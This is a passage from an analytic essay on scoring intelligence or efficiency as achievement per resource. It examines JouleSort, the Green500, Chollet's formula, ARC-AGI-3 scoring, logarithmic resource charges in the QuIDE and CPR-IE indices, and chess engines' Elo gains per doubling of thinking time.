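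They concluded from measurements on their own best machine that this was a mistake. The machine could sort up to about 15 million records in a single pass, and did so about 40% more efficiently than it sorted larger files, which took two passes. Sorting 15 million records took ten seconds, so a similar machine whose sleep mode used little enough power would get its best score by sleeping for the other fifty seconds.

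Larger sorts had a milder problem. The work of sorting N records grows roughly as N log N, so energy rises a little faster than the number of records. The ratio for the largest file was 9% below its peak. If two machines were equally efficient, the one that sorted half as many records in a minute would score higher. The same bias ranks three guesses above a million, but it is small here because sorting, unlike guessing, has nearly constant returns.

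Fixing the energy instead of the time was also difficult, because handhelds drew less than 1 watt and servers over 1,000. A large machine would use up a handheld's energy budget in a fraction of a second, while a small machine would run out of storage before it used up a budget suited to a server. It was also hard to find the number of records that used exactly the budgeted energy, because the power meter alone had an error of 1.5%.

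Rivoire and colleagues therefore fixed the number of records and looked for the machine that used the least energy. They set three classes, of 100 million, a billion and 10 billion records, which they expected to suit laptops, desktops and servers. Because the number of records is fixed within a class, ranking machines by least energy gives the same order as ranking them by most records per joule.

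In the middle class, a machine that the team built from a laptop processor and 13 laptop disks sorted 11,354 records per joule. Their winner in the largest class, a file server, sorted 3,425. A single ranking would have put the server far behind, even though the low-power machine, as built, couldn't have done the server's job. Sorting 10 billion records takes a terabyte each for the input, the output and the temporary files, and the low-power machine had only about 2 terabytes of disk space.

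The designers acknowledged that comparisons across classes are misleading and that the classes would become outdated. If sorting speed grew 1.6-fold a year, a job that took 100 seconds would take about ten after five years, and a class is no longer worth running once every machine finishes it in a few seconds.

### The Green500: a bar set by the 500th-fastest machine

The TOP500 list ranks the world's supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, a test called Linpack. The Green500 ranks the same machines by Linpack speed per watt. A machine must therefore be about as fast as the 500th machine on the TOP500 to be ranked on efficiency.

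KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, led the Green500 in June 2026. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists its efficiency as 73.28 gigaflops (billion operations per second) per watt and its speed as 3.046 petaflops (million billion operations per second), which placed it 446th by raw speed. The fastest machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, 2026), about 720 times KAIROS's speed. The most efficient supercomputer on the list therefore only just qualified for it, as the guessing example would predict.

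KAIROS's first place is only weak evidence that small machines are more efficient. The second- and third-placed machines have the same architecture. ROMEO-2025 is 3.2 times as fast as KAIROS and only 3% less efficient, while the Levante GPU extension is smaller than ROMEO-2025 but slightly less efficient. TOP500 notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly with size, which gives smaller machines an advantage when the technology is identical. But the ten most efficient machines have an average speed rank of 255, almost exactly the middle of the list.

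The complaint that speed per watt favors small machines is nearly as old as the Green500. Scogland, Subramaniam and Feng report heated debate over it in *Emerging Trends on the Evolving Green500*. The argument is that Linpack speed grows less than proportionally with the number of processors, while power grows at least proportionally. Their data for the first years didn't support this. From 2007 to 2010, the 30 greenest machines had average speed ranks of 76, 123, 162 and 106, well above the middle, and the world's fastest machine was among the 30 in every year but 2009. Design differences, especially large numbers of simple processor cores, mattered more than size.

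Even so, the organizers changed the rules to help large machines. From November 2010 a team could enter part of a machine, as long as that part was faster than the 500th machine on the TOP500. A team with a large system can therefore enter a part that is only just fast enough, like the skilled searcher that drops to 32 draws. Teams can also slow their machines down. Wu Feng, the list's founder, explained in Green Computing Report's *Green500 Founder on Getting to Exascale* (2013) that a team may submit a separate run in a more energy-efficient mode, provided it still meets the entry speed. KAIROS's listed speed and power, 3.05 petaflops and 46 kilowatts, give only about 66 gigaflops per watt, so its official figure of 73.28 probably comes from such a run.

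*Towards Efficient Supercomputing* (Hsu, Kuehn and Poole, 2012) relays the criticism that speed per watt is useful for ranking technologies but can't rank supercomputers, because it contains no information about size. The paper proposes keeping speed and efficiency as separate scores and ranking machines in layers, so that no machine beats another in its layer on both scores. On the June 2011 data, the top layer held three machines, ranked 1st, 5th and 109th by speed. This is the Pareto comparison again, and it needs no threshold, but it would put a very small, very efficient machine in the top layer beside the fastest one.

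### Chollet's formula

Benchmarks for supercomputers can take for granted that speed is worth having. A measure of intelligence has to say what the threshold is a threshold of. François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a formula in 2019 that defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The resource is information: what a system knows at the start and what it learns in training. With some subscripts removed, the formula is

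I = Avg_T [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C p_C · GD / (P + E) ].

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| I | The system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks |
| T | One task. Avg_T is the average over all tasks in the range |
| θ_T | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| ω_T | The value that the tester places on solving it |
| C | A curriculum: the situations, responses and feedback that make up one course of training |
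| p_C | The probability of that curriculum |
| GD | Generalization difficulty: the share of the solution's information that neither the system's starting state nor the simplest program that is perfect in training supplies |
| P | Priors: the share of the solution's information that the system has at the start |
| E | Experience: the relevant new information it receives in training, measured on the same scale |

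"The solution" here means the shortest program that performs at skill θ_T. Using a long program or a slow computer does not directly lower the score, because the denominator counts only information relevant to the task.

Σ_C covers only the curricula that bring the system up to skill θ_T, so training that ends below that threshold adds nothing to the sum.

An invented example, with ω_T, θ_T and p_C all equal to 1, shows why the threshold matters. A good learner starts with a tenth of the information in the solution and gets the rest from training, so P + E is 1. If GD is 0.4, it scores 0.4. A blank program starts with a thousandth of the information, gets another thousandth from one lesson and learns nothing useful. Almost the whole solution is still missing, so GD is about 1. If the sum included failed curricula, the program would score about 1/0.002, or 500. Systems that had been taught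 almost nothing would then score high, especially on tasks where the lessons helped least. The threshold excludes failed curricula, so the blank program scores zero.

The thermostat scores about zero for a different reason. Its designer built the solution in, so GD is close to 0 and P is close to 1. An ordinary chess engine also scores about zero when judged on chess. Chollet intended this result, because he attributes the intelligence behind a hand-written chess program to its programmers.

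Chollet also gives a version without a fixed threshold, which replaces θ_T with the highest skill the system can reach. A weak system then always qualifies, but it gets less credit because the formula multiplies by its skill. Its denominator isn't necessarily small either. P and E are measured as shares of the solution at the system's own skill level, and poor solutions are usually short, so even a little information can be a large share. Measuring information as a share of what the task requires reduces the advantage of being small, with or without a threshold.

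Like Kolmogorov complexity, these quantities are impossible to calculate exactly, so a practical test has to use something that a tester can count.

### ARC-AGI-3: counting moves on completed levels

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests based on this idea of intelligence. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third test, a set of 135 unfamiliar turn-based games. Players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. The resource is actions, meaning moves that affect the game. Reasoning between moves doesn't count, so the score penalizes blind trial and error in the game but not a long calculation before each move.

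ARC Prize counts actions only on completed levels. An unfinished level scores zero, however few moves the player made. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a completed level scores

(h/a)²,

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the number used by the median person among those who finished the level on a first attempt. Taking twice as many actions as that person earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. The most a level can score is 1.15. (The formula printed in the technical report would allow 1.32, because it applies the limit before squaring, but its text also gives 115%.)

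Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, and a game's score can't exceed the total weight of the levels completed. A player that finishes only the first level can therefore get at most 6.7%, even if it uses half as many moves as a human. This stops a player from winning by being extremely efficient on the easy part.

The threshold on completion is not absolute, though. A player that matches people on the first level and then stops scores one-fifteenth, or about 6.7%. Because the rules square efficiency, a player that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. With four times the human number, it scores 6.25%, slightly less than the player that stopped after one level.

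Completing a level also requires a minimum number of bits of optimization. The designers' rule was to accept a level only if a player choosing moves at random would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Measured against random play, finishing such a level takes at least log₂ 10,000, or 13.3, bits. Opening levels can be easier, and the designers put the chance of solving one of them at random at exactly 1 in 355, or 8.5 bits. A random player would need thousands of attempts to finish a level that meets the rule, but official tests of AI models end a level after five times as many actions as a human takes.

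The upper limit on each level's score controls the ratio as much as the threshold does. If people need 20 actions and a program finds an exploit that takes two, h/a is 10 and its square is 100, enough to dominate the average across levels. With the score limited to 1.15, a tiny denominator scores little more than an ordinary human one. The thermostat's lead over the chess engine depended on having no such limit.

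This also means that the score is a poor measure of systems that have overtaken people. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% in a setup that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A model that needed only a tenth as many actions as the human baseline would score about the same.

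The ranking depends on the resource here too, because the model is more efficient than people per action but much less efficient per dollar. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize therefore plots score against cost on its leaderboard, without dividing one by the other.

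### Where to put the bar

One objection to thresholds is that someone has to choose them, and the choice decides the winner. The Green500's threshold depends on the length of a list, and the 501st-fastest machine is not fundamentally different from the 500th. Feng defended the threshold to Green Computing Report by comparing it to the minimum that a car must meet to count as drivable. That is a good argument for having a threshold, but it doesn't settle where to set it. When the organizers added a Little Green500 with a lower entry requirement, a different machine led that list in June 2010, with 815 megaflops per watt against 773 for the leader of the main list.

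ARC Prize originally compared players with the second-best human on each level. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number of moves out of reach, so the comparison partly measured luck. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains ARC Prize's switch to the median person and its increase in the limit per level from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, which is reassuring because it suggests that the exact cutoff matters little.

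A minimum threshold can also make scores jump at the boundary. The speed needed to enter the TOP500 rose from 2.662 petaflops in June 2026 to 2.857 in November (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). Another rise of the same proportion would take it to about 3.07, just above KAIROS's 3.046, and KAIROS would go from eligible for first place to unranked without changing. ARC Prize's cutoff has a much smaller effect. A level finished at five times the human number of actions earns only 4%, so missing the cutoff loses at most that 4%.

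A minimum threshold doesn't rank the systems that fall below it, which is a serious loss when most systems fail. At ARC-AGI-3's release, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, too close together to reveal much about their differences. Similarly, the phone that thinks like a second-grader would fail a threshold set at third-grade level, and we would learn nothing else about it.

Using several thresholds helps with all of these problems. JouleSort's three classes let a laptop and a server each compete at a suitable size, and a machine that can't sort a terabyte can still be ranked in a smaller class. The Graph500, which tests computers on searching large networks, has a separate energy ranking for small data sets. In Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), the leading machines in that class each consist of a single node, and the top-ranked one draws about 83 watts. These machines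 can lead their own class without displacing machines built for larger problems. Chollet's formula goes further by giving every task its own threshold θ_T, so a system that misses one threshold loses only that task's share of the score. A tester still has to choose the thresholds and the values ω_T, and Chollet treats both choices as subjective.

Separate classes produce several winners, though, and combining them into one score can bring the original problem back. Consider a hypothetical test with bars at 5, 10, 15 and 20 bits, where a searcher's score is the sum of its bits per draw at each bar it clears. A blind searcher that clears all four, using 32, 1,024, 32,768 and about a million draws, scores 0.1665, nearly all of it from the lowest bar. A searcher that clears only the lowest bar, using 30 draws, scores 0.1667 and wins.

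The remedy is to compare each result with a reference for the same bar before adding the results together, as ARC Prize does with the median human. If the reference is the number of draws a blind searcher needs, the searcher that clears every bar scores 1 on each of the four. The other searcher scores 32/30, or 1.07, on one bar and zero on the other three.

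## A logarithmic charge for resources

The second repair compares a system with a blind searcher at every level of achievement, not only at a few chosen bars, by dividing optimization power by the logarithm of the resources used. Blind guessing then scores about 1, or one bit per doubling, whether it makes two draws or a billion, so a guesser gains nothing by stopping early and little by running longer. If we use the exact average optimization power of random guessing and subtract that of a single draw, the score is 0.72 for two draws, 0.94 for 1,024 and 0.97 for a million. These scores, like the other calculated figures below that have no citation, follow from the definitions and are not published results.

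The skilled searcher that gets twice as many bits as a blind one scores 2 at every size. That seems right, because such skill is hard to achieve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay on language models that improve by computing for longer, describes an exponentially rising need for compute as the signature of brute force. It counts a steeper slope on a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute as substantial progress. Its example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that can't affect its choice. Pruning halves the exponent in the amount of compute the search needs, which doubles the slope.

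The logarithmic ratio works less well when a searcher has a head start, because it still favors the smallest search. A searcher that draws only from the best 1/1,024 of the candidates starts 10 bits ahead. It scores 11 with two draws, 2 with 1,024 draws and 1.33 with about a billion, although its head start is the same each time.

### Zero and the choice of unit

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so any system that achieves something with one unit of resources, such as a thermostat making a single decision, has an infinite score. Just above one unit, the denominator is tiny, so a system that achieves 1 bit of optimization with 1.01 joules scores about 70. Below one unit, the logarithm is negative, so if two systems each use half a joule, the one that achieves more gets the lower score.

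Researchers do use bare logarithms. *Neuro-Symbolic Activation Discovery* (2026) scores small neural networks by dividing AUC, a measure of classification quality that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection, by log₁₀ of the number of parameters. The paper's stated reasons are that a network's capacity grows less than proportionally with its size, and that a logarithm penalizes each order of magnitude. The formula may work well enough among networks with thousands of parameters, but a network that guesses at random and has between 2 and 70 parameters would score higher than a perfect network with 5,000 parameters, which scores 0.27.

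The second fault is that the ranking depends on the unit. For example, one system might get 10 bits from 1,024 operations and another 3 bits from 4 operations.

| Unit of resources | 10 bits, 1,024 operations | 3 bits, 4 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 10/10 = 1.0 | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| Quarter-operations | 10/12 = 0.83 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The two rows describe the same systems and differ only in the unit. Measuring in quarter-operations multiplies both counts by 4, which adds 2 to both logarithms. That doubles the small system's denominator but raises the large one's by only a fifth. The large system takes the lead once the unit is smaller than about 1/2.7 of an operation. With very fine units, the added constant makes the two denominators nearly equal, and the ranking depends on achievement alone.

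The plain ratio doesn't have this problem, because changing the unit multiplies every score by the same factor. Evaluations can simply be counted, but time, energy and memory have no natural unit. A system shouldn't be judged more intelligent because its tester switched from seconds to milliseconds.

### The QuIDE index

Quantization means storing a neural network's parameters with fewer bits each, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. Jiang (2026), in *QuIDE*, proposed an "Intelligence Index" for choosing how far to go:

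I = C·P / log₂(T + 1).

C is the compression factor (a network cut from 32 bits per parameter to 8 has C = 4), P is accuracy, and T is the time in milliseconds to process a batch. Adding 1 inside the logarithm keeps the denominator from going negative, but the denominator is still zero when T is zero.

Jiang wanted a charge that starts at zero, always rises, and rises more slowly as T grows. A square root also meets these conditions, so they don't single out the logarithm. Jiang correctly points out that the base of the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, but the unit of time does affect it. The paper's measurements of ResNet-18, an image classifier, provide an example.

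| Version of ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Time | Index, T in milliseconds | Index, T in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 94.93% | 8.87 ms | 0.575 | 149 |
| 8-bit | 94.84% | 23.33 ms | 0.824 | 114 |

The last column recalculates the index with T in seconds. When T is much smaller than 1, log₂(T + 1) is nearly proportional to T, so the index again behaves almost like an ordinary ratio, and the faster version scores higher.

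The index can also give a broken model the highest score. On Llama-3-8B, a language model, it rises with every cut in precision, from 13.45 for the 16-bit original to 70.0 for the 2-bit version. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%, the original answers 66.6% of questions correctly and the 2-bit version 35.0%. Jiang presents this as a false result and adds a gated index, which replaces P with the number of percentage points by which accuracy exceeds a threshold, or with zero if it falls short. With the threshold at 60%, the 4-bit version scores highest, at 2.58, followed by the 8-bit version at 2.36.

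In this case the ranking of the usable versions is sensitive to the threshold, although Jiang reports that such rankings hold over a wide range of thresholds. With a threshold of 61%, the same formula gives 1.97 for the 8-bit version and 1.72 for the 4-bit version, and the two switch places at about 60.5%.

### The axioms of CPR-IE

Jiang's later measure tries to derive the logarithm instead of choosing it. Jiang (2026), in *CPR-IE*, defines a score for "Compression–Prediction–Resource Intelligence Efficiency":

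I = C^α · P^β / [1 + ln(1 + T/T₀)]^γ.

C compares the length of a reference description of the data with the length the system needs. P measures the quality of the system's predictions and falls exponentially as its average loss, or penalty for error, grows. T is the amount of one resource, and T₀ is a reference amount in the same unit. The exponents α, β and γ are positive and set how much each part matters.

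Six axioms lead to the formula. The first three concern the burden that resource use imposes, written B(x), where x = T/T₀.

1. Using more resources always increases the burden.
2. Successive proportional expansions add their burdens. If one step multiplies 1 + x by some factor and the next multiplies it by another, the total burden is the sum of the burdens of the two steps.
3. Near zero, the burden grows at the same rate as x.

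The other three concern how the parts combine into a score.

4. The score varies smoothly, without jumps. It rises with compression and prediction and falls with burden.
5. Multiplying one part by a given factor changes the score by a fixed factor, whatever the starting values.
6. A system with a value of 1 on every part scores 1.

The logarithm comes mainly from the second axiom. If u = 1 + x and G(u) is the burden at that level, the axiom becomes G(u·v) = G(u) + G(v). Going from u = 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8 must therefore each add the same burden. The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation for all factors are multiples of the logarithm, and the third axiom fixes the multiple at 1. So B(x) = ln(1 + x), and each doubling of u adds ln 2, or about 0.693. A similar argument shows that the fifth axiom requires powers, because multiplying a part by two factors in turn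 must change the score as much as multiplying it once by their product.

Jiang illustrates the formula with three systems, setting all the exponents and T₀ to 1.

| System | C | P | T | Denominator | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 + ln 2 = 1.693 | 2.36 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 + ln 2 = 1.693 | 2.36 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 + ln 5 = 2.609 | 1.53 |

All three systems have a numerator of 4, so any difference in their scores comes from the denominator. System c uses four times the resources of a or b, and its score is about a third lower. Under a plain ratio, it would be three-quarters lower. The tie between a and b depends on the exponents. If α is 2 and the others stay at 1, a scores 9.45 and b still scores 2.36.

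There is a gap between the axioms and the formula. The first three axioms show that the burden B is logarithmic, but the score divides by 1 + B, and that step is a definition. Jiang's reason for it is that 1 + B equals 1 when a system uses no resources. The exponential of B also equals 1 there, and dividing by it satisfies all six axioms just as well. Since the exponential undoes the logarithm, the denominator becomes (1 + T/T₀)^γ. With γ = 1 this is almost the original resource ratio, so the axioms don't force a logarithmic charge on the score at all. (This objection is a derivation from Jiang's definitions, and the paper does not discuss it.)

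### Free systems and empty programs

The added 1 keeps the denominator from going to zero. As T goes to zero, the denominator goes to 1 and the score goes to C^α · P^β, which is finite, so a system can no longer get an unlimited score by using almost no resources. For given values of C and P, though, a system still scores highest by using no resources at all.

The numerator could make the ratio infinite again. An empty program has almost no length, so C would be enormous if it counted only the program's length. Jiang prevents this by also counting leftover coding error, the bits needed to correct the system's predictions until they reproduce the data exactly. An empty program predicts nothing, so the whole data set counts as error.

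Suppose the data are a million yes-or-no outcomes, and the reference description lists them in a million bits. The empty program leaves all million bits to be recorded, so its C is 1. A model that takes 100,000 bits to write down and leaves 400,000 bits of error totals 500,000 bits, so its C is 2. If C ignored the error, the model's C would be 10 and a one-bit program's would be a million.

The logarithmic charge keeps the empty program's score modest, but a useful model can still score lower. Let P be e^(−loss), with the loss in bits per outcome. The empty program's loss is 1 and the model's is 0.4, so the model's P is 1.82 times as high and its C·P is 3.64 times as high. With exponents of 1, the model scores lower than the empty program once its denominator passes 3.64, which happens when it uses about 13 times T₀. If T₀ were one joule, the empty program would rank above a model that uses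 20 joules and halves the length of the data.

The added 1 also spoils the neutrality that made the logarithm attractive. The table below scores blind guessing using an adaptation of Jiang's formula, with optimization power in bits as the numerator.

| Draws | Bits divided by log₂ n | Jiang's charge, T₀ = 1 draw | Jiang's charge, T₀ = 1,000 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
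| 285 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 6.52 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 5.86 |
| about a billion | 1.00 | 1.38 | 2.02 |

When T₀ is one draw, a longer blind search always scores higher, though never above 1.44. When T₀ is 1,000 draws, blind search scores highest at about 285 draws. T₀ determines which size scores best, much as fixed overhead did in the plain ratio, and that size has nothing to do with skill.

### Changing the reference amount

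CPR-IE formally removes the dependence on units. Switching from operations to quarter-operations multiplies both T and T₀ by four, so their ratio stays the same. The added 1 also makes the formula less fragile than QuIDE. With exponents of 1, CPR-IE ranks the 8-bit ResNet above the 16-bit one for every T₀.

But someone still has to choose T₀. Jiang states in a proposition, without a written proof, that changing T₀ alone can change rankings. The three-system example can't show this, because its numerators are equal and the systems that use fewer resources rank higher at any T₀. The earlier pair of systems proves it, again with bits in the numerator.

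| T₀, in operations | 10 bits, 1,024 operations | 3 bits, 4 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 5.86 | 2.99 |

The ranking reverses twice as T₀ varies. When T₀ is very large, both systems use a small fraction of it and their charges are almost zero. When T₀ is very small, both charges are large, but the difference between them is proportionally small. The charge is most sensitive to resource use between these extremes. With γ = 1, a 1% increase in resources lowers the score by at most about 0.32%, reached when a system uses about 2.1 times T₀. Under the plain ratio, the same increase lowers the score by about 1% at every level of resource use.

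Real models show the same effect. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured language models' accuracy on 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science, and the average number of tokens they generated. A later update covers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort. The last three columns apply Jiang's charge to those results, with accuracy in percent as the numerator.

| Effort | Accuracy | Tokens | T₀ = 1 | T₀ = 1,000 | T₀ = 1,000,000 |
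| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.0% | 260 | 3.96 | 21.1 | 26.0 |
| Low | 75.0% | 1,603 | 8.95 | **38.3** | 74.9 |
| Medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | **9.10** | 31.4 | 85.6 |
| High | 88.5% | 10,018 | 8.67 | 26.0 | 87.6 |
| Extra high | 90.0% | 13,271 | 8.58 | 24.6 | **88.8** |

Each of the three choices of T₀ gives a different winner. The setting without reasoning never wins, even though it has the highest accuracy per token of the five, and this counts in the formula's favor. Du and colleagues subtract a logarithmic penalty rather than divide by it. Similarly, Levin complexity, in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.

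Jiang responds that T₀ is part of the testing protocol and that a new T₀ defines a new measurement. That is reasonable for an engineer with a fixed device and a known budget. It is less helpful for deciding which of two systems is more intelligent, and Jiang says that CPR-IE is not a definition of intelligence.

### Evidence for a logarithm

Jiang concedes that the second axiom encodes the logarithm "almost by definition", but defends the axioms as turning a habit into explicit claims that data could refute. The paper contains no experiments, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

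Waiting time is the most favorable case for a logarithmic charge. Egger (2014), in *QoE Analysis for Interactive Internet Applications in the Presence of Delay*, tested whether people's ratings of an online service follow the logarithm of the time they wait. Data from two laboratory studies and a field trial supported this for file downloads and simple web browsing, but Egger rejected it for complex browsing. The supporting results also cover only how annoying a delay feels, which is just one of the burdens that resource use imposes.

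Money and energy fit the axiom badly, because at a fixed price the second thousand joules costs as much as the first. Forethought notes that OpenAI's o3 model, at its most expensive setting, cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. If T₀ is $3, Jiang's denominator is 1.69 for the person and 7.91 for the model, so a thousandfold difference in cost becomes less than a fivefold difference in the charge. The essay criticizes logarithmic cost axes for making this kind of spending look like healthy progress, and the same criticism applies to a logarithmic denominator.

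A better argument for the logarithm is that performance may grow logarithmically with resources. When Du and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the best accuracy at each level of token use, accuracy rose by up to about 14 percentage points per doubling of tokens. If returns are logarithmic, as they are for blind search, a logarithmic charge compares a system with what its resources would ordinarily achieve. But this is a claim about performance rather than burden. It falls outside Jiang's axioms and would need a separate check for each kind of task.

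The QuIDE experiments don't test the logarithm either. Jiang compared the index with versions that leave out time or compression, but not with one that uses a different charge for time. Dividing by T itself in the gated index would change its top choice for ResNet-18 from 8 bits to 16 on both image collections tested. The paper favors 8 bits there because the gated index peaks at 8 bits, so that preference is not evidence that the index has the right shape.

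### What the screen concedes

Jiang applies CPR-IE only to systems that have already met hard limits, such as a maximum T and a minimum P. This is a minimum threshold, and it concedes that the formula can't exclude useless systems by itself. The empty program could beat the 20-joule model above, and what would stop it is the minimum on P. With QuIDE's values for C and P, T₀ at 1 millisecond and exponents of 1, the newer formula also still puts the 2-bit Llama first, at 74.2 against 59.7 for the 4-bit version. (Counting leftover coding error in C would narrow that gap or close it.)

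The screen is also hard to reconcile with the fifth axiom, which makes doubling the compression worth the same factor at every level of accuracy. Doubling the compression of a model that fails the screen is worth nothing. Jiang allows that such interactions may be appropriate where safety is critical, and recommends applying the hard constraints first and then the formula.

Even so, a threshold works better with a logarithmic charge than with the plain ratio. Suppose two blind searchers both meet a 10-bit threshold, one with 1,024 draws and the other with about a million. The smaller has 512 times as many bits per draw. Under Jiang's charge with T₀ at one draw, the larger scores 7% higher, so the exact position of the threshold matters much less.

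## Game engines given more time: scoring marginal returns

Robin Hanson objected in 2008 to dividing by any measure of resources, which he said "makes little sense." He proposed a production function instead, in an exchange that Yudkowsky quotes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. This function gives the output a system would produce on a particular task from each possible mix of inputs, so it covers what the system would achieve with more time or less memory, as well as what it achieves now.

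Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the usual economic version as

Y = A · L^α · K^β.

Y is output, L is labor, K is capital, and A is a multiplier for productivity that the inputs don't explain. The exponents α and β lie between 0 and 1, so each input has diminishing returns. The marginal return on an input is the partial derivative of Y with respect to that input. For capital, this is the extra output per unit of capital when K increases slightly and labor is held fixed.

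In tests, Stockfish, a free chess engine, gained almost nothing from extra memory once it had plenty, but a lot from extra thinking time. The tests measure strength in Elo points. A player with a 100-point lead should score about 64% against the weaker player, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. According to the project's *Useful data* page, halving the engine's working memory from 64 megabytes to 32 changed its rating by about 4 points, well within the margin of error, while halving it from 2 megabytes to 1 lowered the rating by 18 points. In another test, eight times as much thinking time added 218 points. Surplus money is much like surplus memory. The participant who remarked that surplus money doesn't make its owner stupider was defending Hanson, and argued that adding money or hardware moves an agent along its production function, that improving the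 function takes innovation, and that "intelligence" should refer to the improvement.

Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would measure output. Economists can count interchangeable goods or use market prices to compare different ones, but a mind may produce a hypothesis or a drug design. Using market prices means relying on hedge funds to value these outputs, and someone then has to work out how smart the hedge funds are. Inputs are hard to measure for the same reason. If a mind would swap two units of processing for one of memory, memory may be twice as valuable, or the mind may be half as good at using its processor.

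Hanson answered that dividing output by resources was wrong even if output was measured in Yudkowsky's bits, and that a production function was "far closer to reality", though it left out some details. He also admitted that it was hard to group tasks and inputs sensibly and to decide which of a system's features count as its intelligence. Yudkowsky then asked whether a partial derivative, which divides extra output by extra resources, was much less naive than dividing the totals.

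Under the textbook formula, systems with the same β rank in the same order whether they are scored by marginal or average return on capital. The partial derivative of output with respect to capital is β · Y/K, which is β times the average return. If β is 1/2, a system with four times the capital and the same labor produces twice the output, so its average and marginal returns are both half as large.

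### Three kinds of marginal return

A score based on marginal returns could mean at least three things. An *own-scale* score is the extra bits a system gains per extra unit of resources, measured at the resource level that system uses. A *common-budget* score is the same quantity measured with every system at the same resource level. A *per-doubling* score is the extra bits a system gains when its resources double.

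The table applies them to blind searchers, the skilled searcher that gets twice their bits, and the searcher with a 10-bit head start. These figures are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published results.

| Searcher | Own-scale, bits from the next draw | Common-budget, after a million draws | Per-doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind, 3 draws | 0.415 | 0.0000014 | 1 |
| Blind, a million draws | 0.0000014 | 0.0000014 | 1 |
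| Skilled, a million draws | 0.0000029 | 0.0000029 | 2 |
| Head start, a million draws | 0.0000014 | 0.0000014 | 1 |

The own-scale score worsens the original bias toward small systems. The derivative of log₂ n is 1/(n ln 2), or about 1.44/n, so it falls as the search gets longer. A search of three guesses scores about 290,000 times higher than a search of a million, compared with 26,500 times higher under the plain ratio. The same happens wherever returns diminish.

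A common budget removes that bias. The two blind searchers, which are the same program at different settings, now get the same score. But someone has to choose the budget, and a tester needs to know how each system performs at that budget, not just at its usual setting.

The per-doubling score is constant for blind search and doesn't need a budget in this example. It also avoids the logarithmic charge's problem with units, since doubling the time means the same thing in seconds and milliseconds. Its weakness is that it leaves out the head start. Ten bits of knowledge about where to look add nothing to the score, because the searcher has them both before and after the doubling.

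A thermostat gets zero on all three scores for a single decision, because rereading the temperature adds no bits. But if the extra evaluations go to new decisions, the thermostat again scores highest.

### Chess engines with twice the time

Chess is a good place to try the per-doubling score because testers have spent decades giving engines extra time. Elo ratings also suit marginal scores better than ratios. Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction and leaves the gain from extra time the same, but it changes the rating per second, which makes that ratio meaningless.

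Thompson and colleagues collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The Deep Blue team had assumed 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling, when planning its hardware. For Go, Thompson and colleagues found 246 points per tenfold increase. They point out that economists usually assume a power law, whereas steady improvement in these games takes exponentially more computing power, as it does in blind search.

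Those figures compare different programs, and newer programs had better algorithms as well as faster machines. Giving one program more time is a cleaner test. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller played the engine Komodo 9.3 against itself, giving one side twice as much time. Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* lists eight such matches, each of 3,000 games. The gain from doubling the time fell from 144 points, when the side with less time had 20 seconds plus 0.2 seconds per move, to 51 points, when it had about 43 minutes plus 25.6 seconds per move. rebel13.nl's *Experiments* describes a similar decline for Stockfish 9 in 2018, from 109 points to 45, although the longest match had only 100 games.

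In 2021 the same website compared 11 engines of very different strengths. rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* gives the Elo gain from each doubling of the average time per move. Six of the engines are shown here.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zevra 2.4 | 2600 | 101 | 95 | 61 | 85 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
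| ProDeo 3.1 | 2800 | 127 | 92 | 112 | 88 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |

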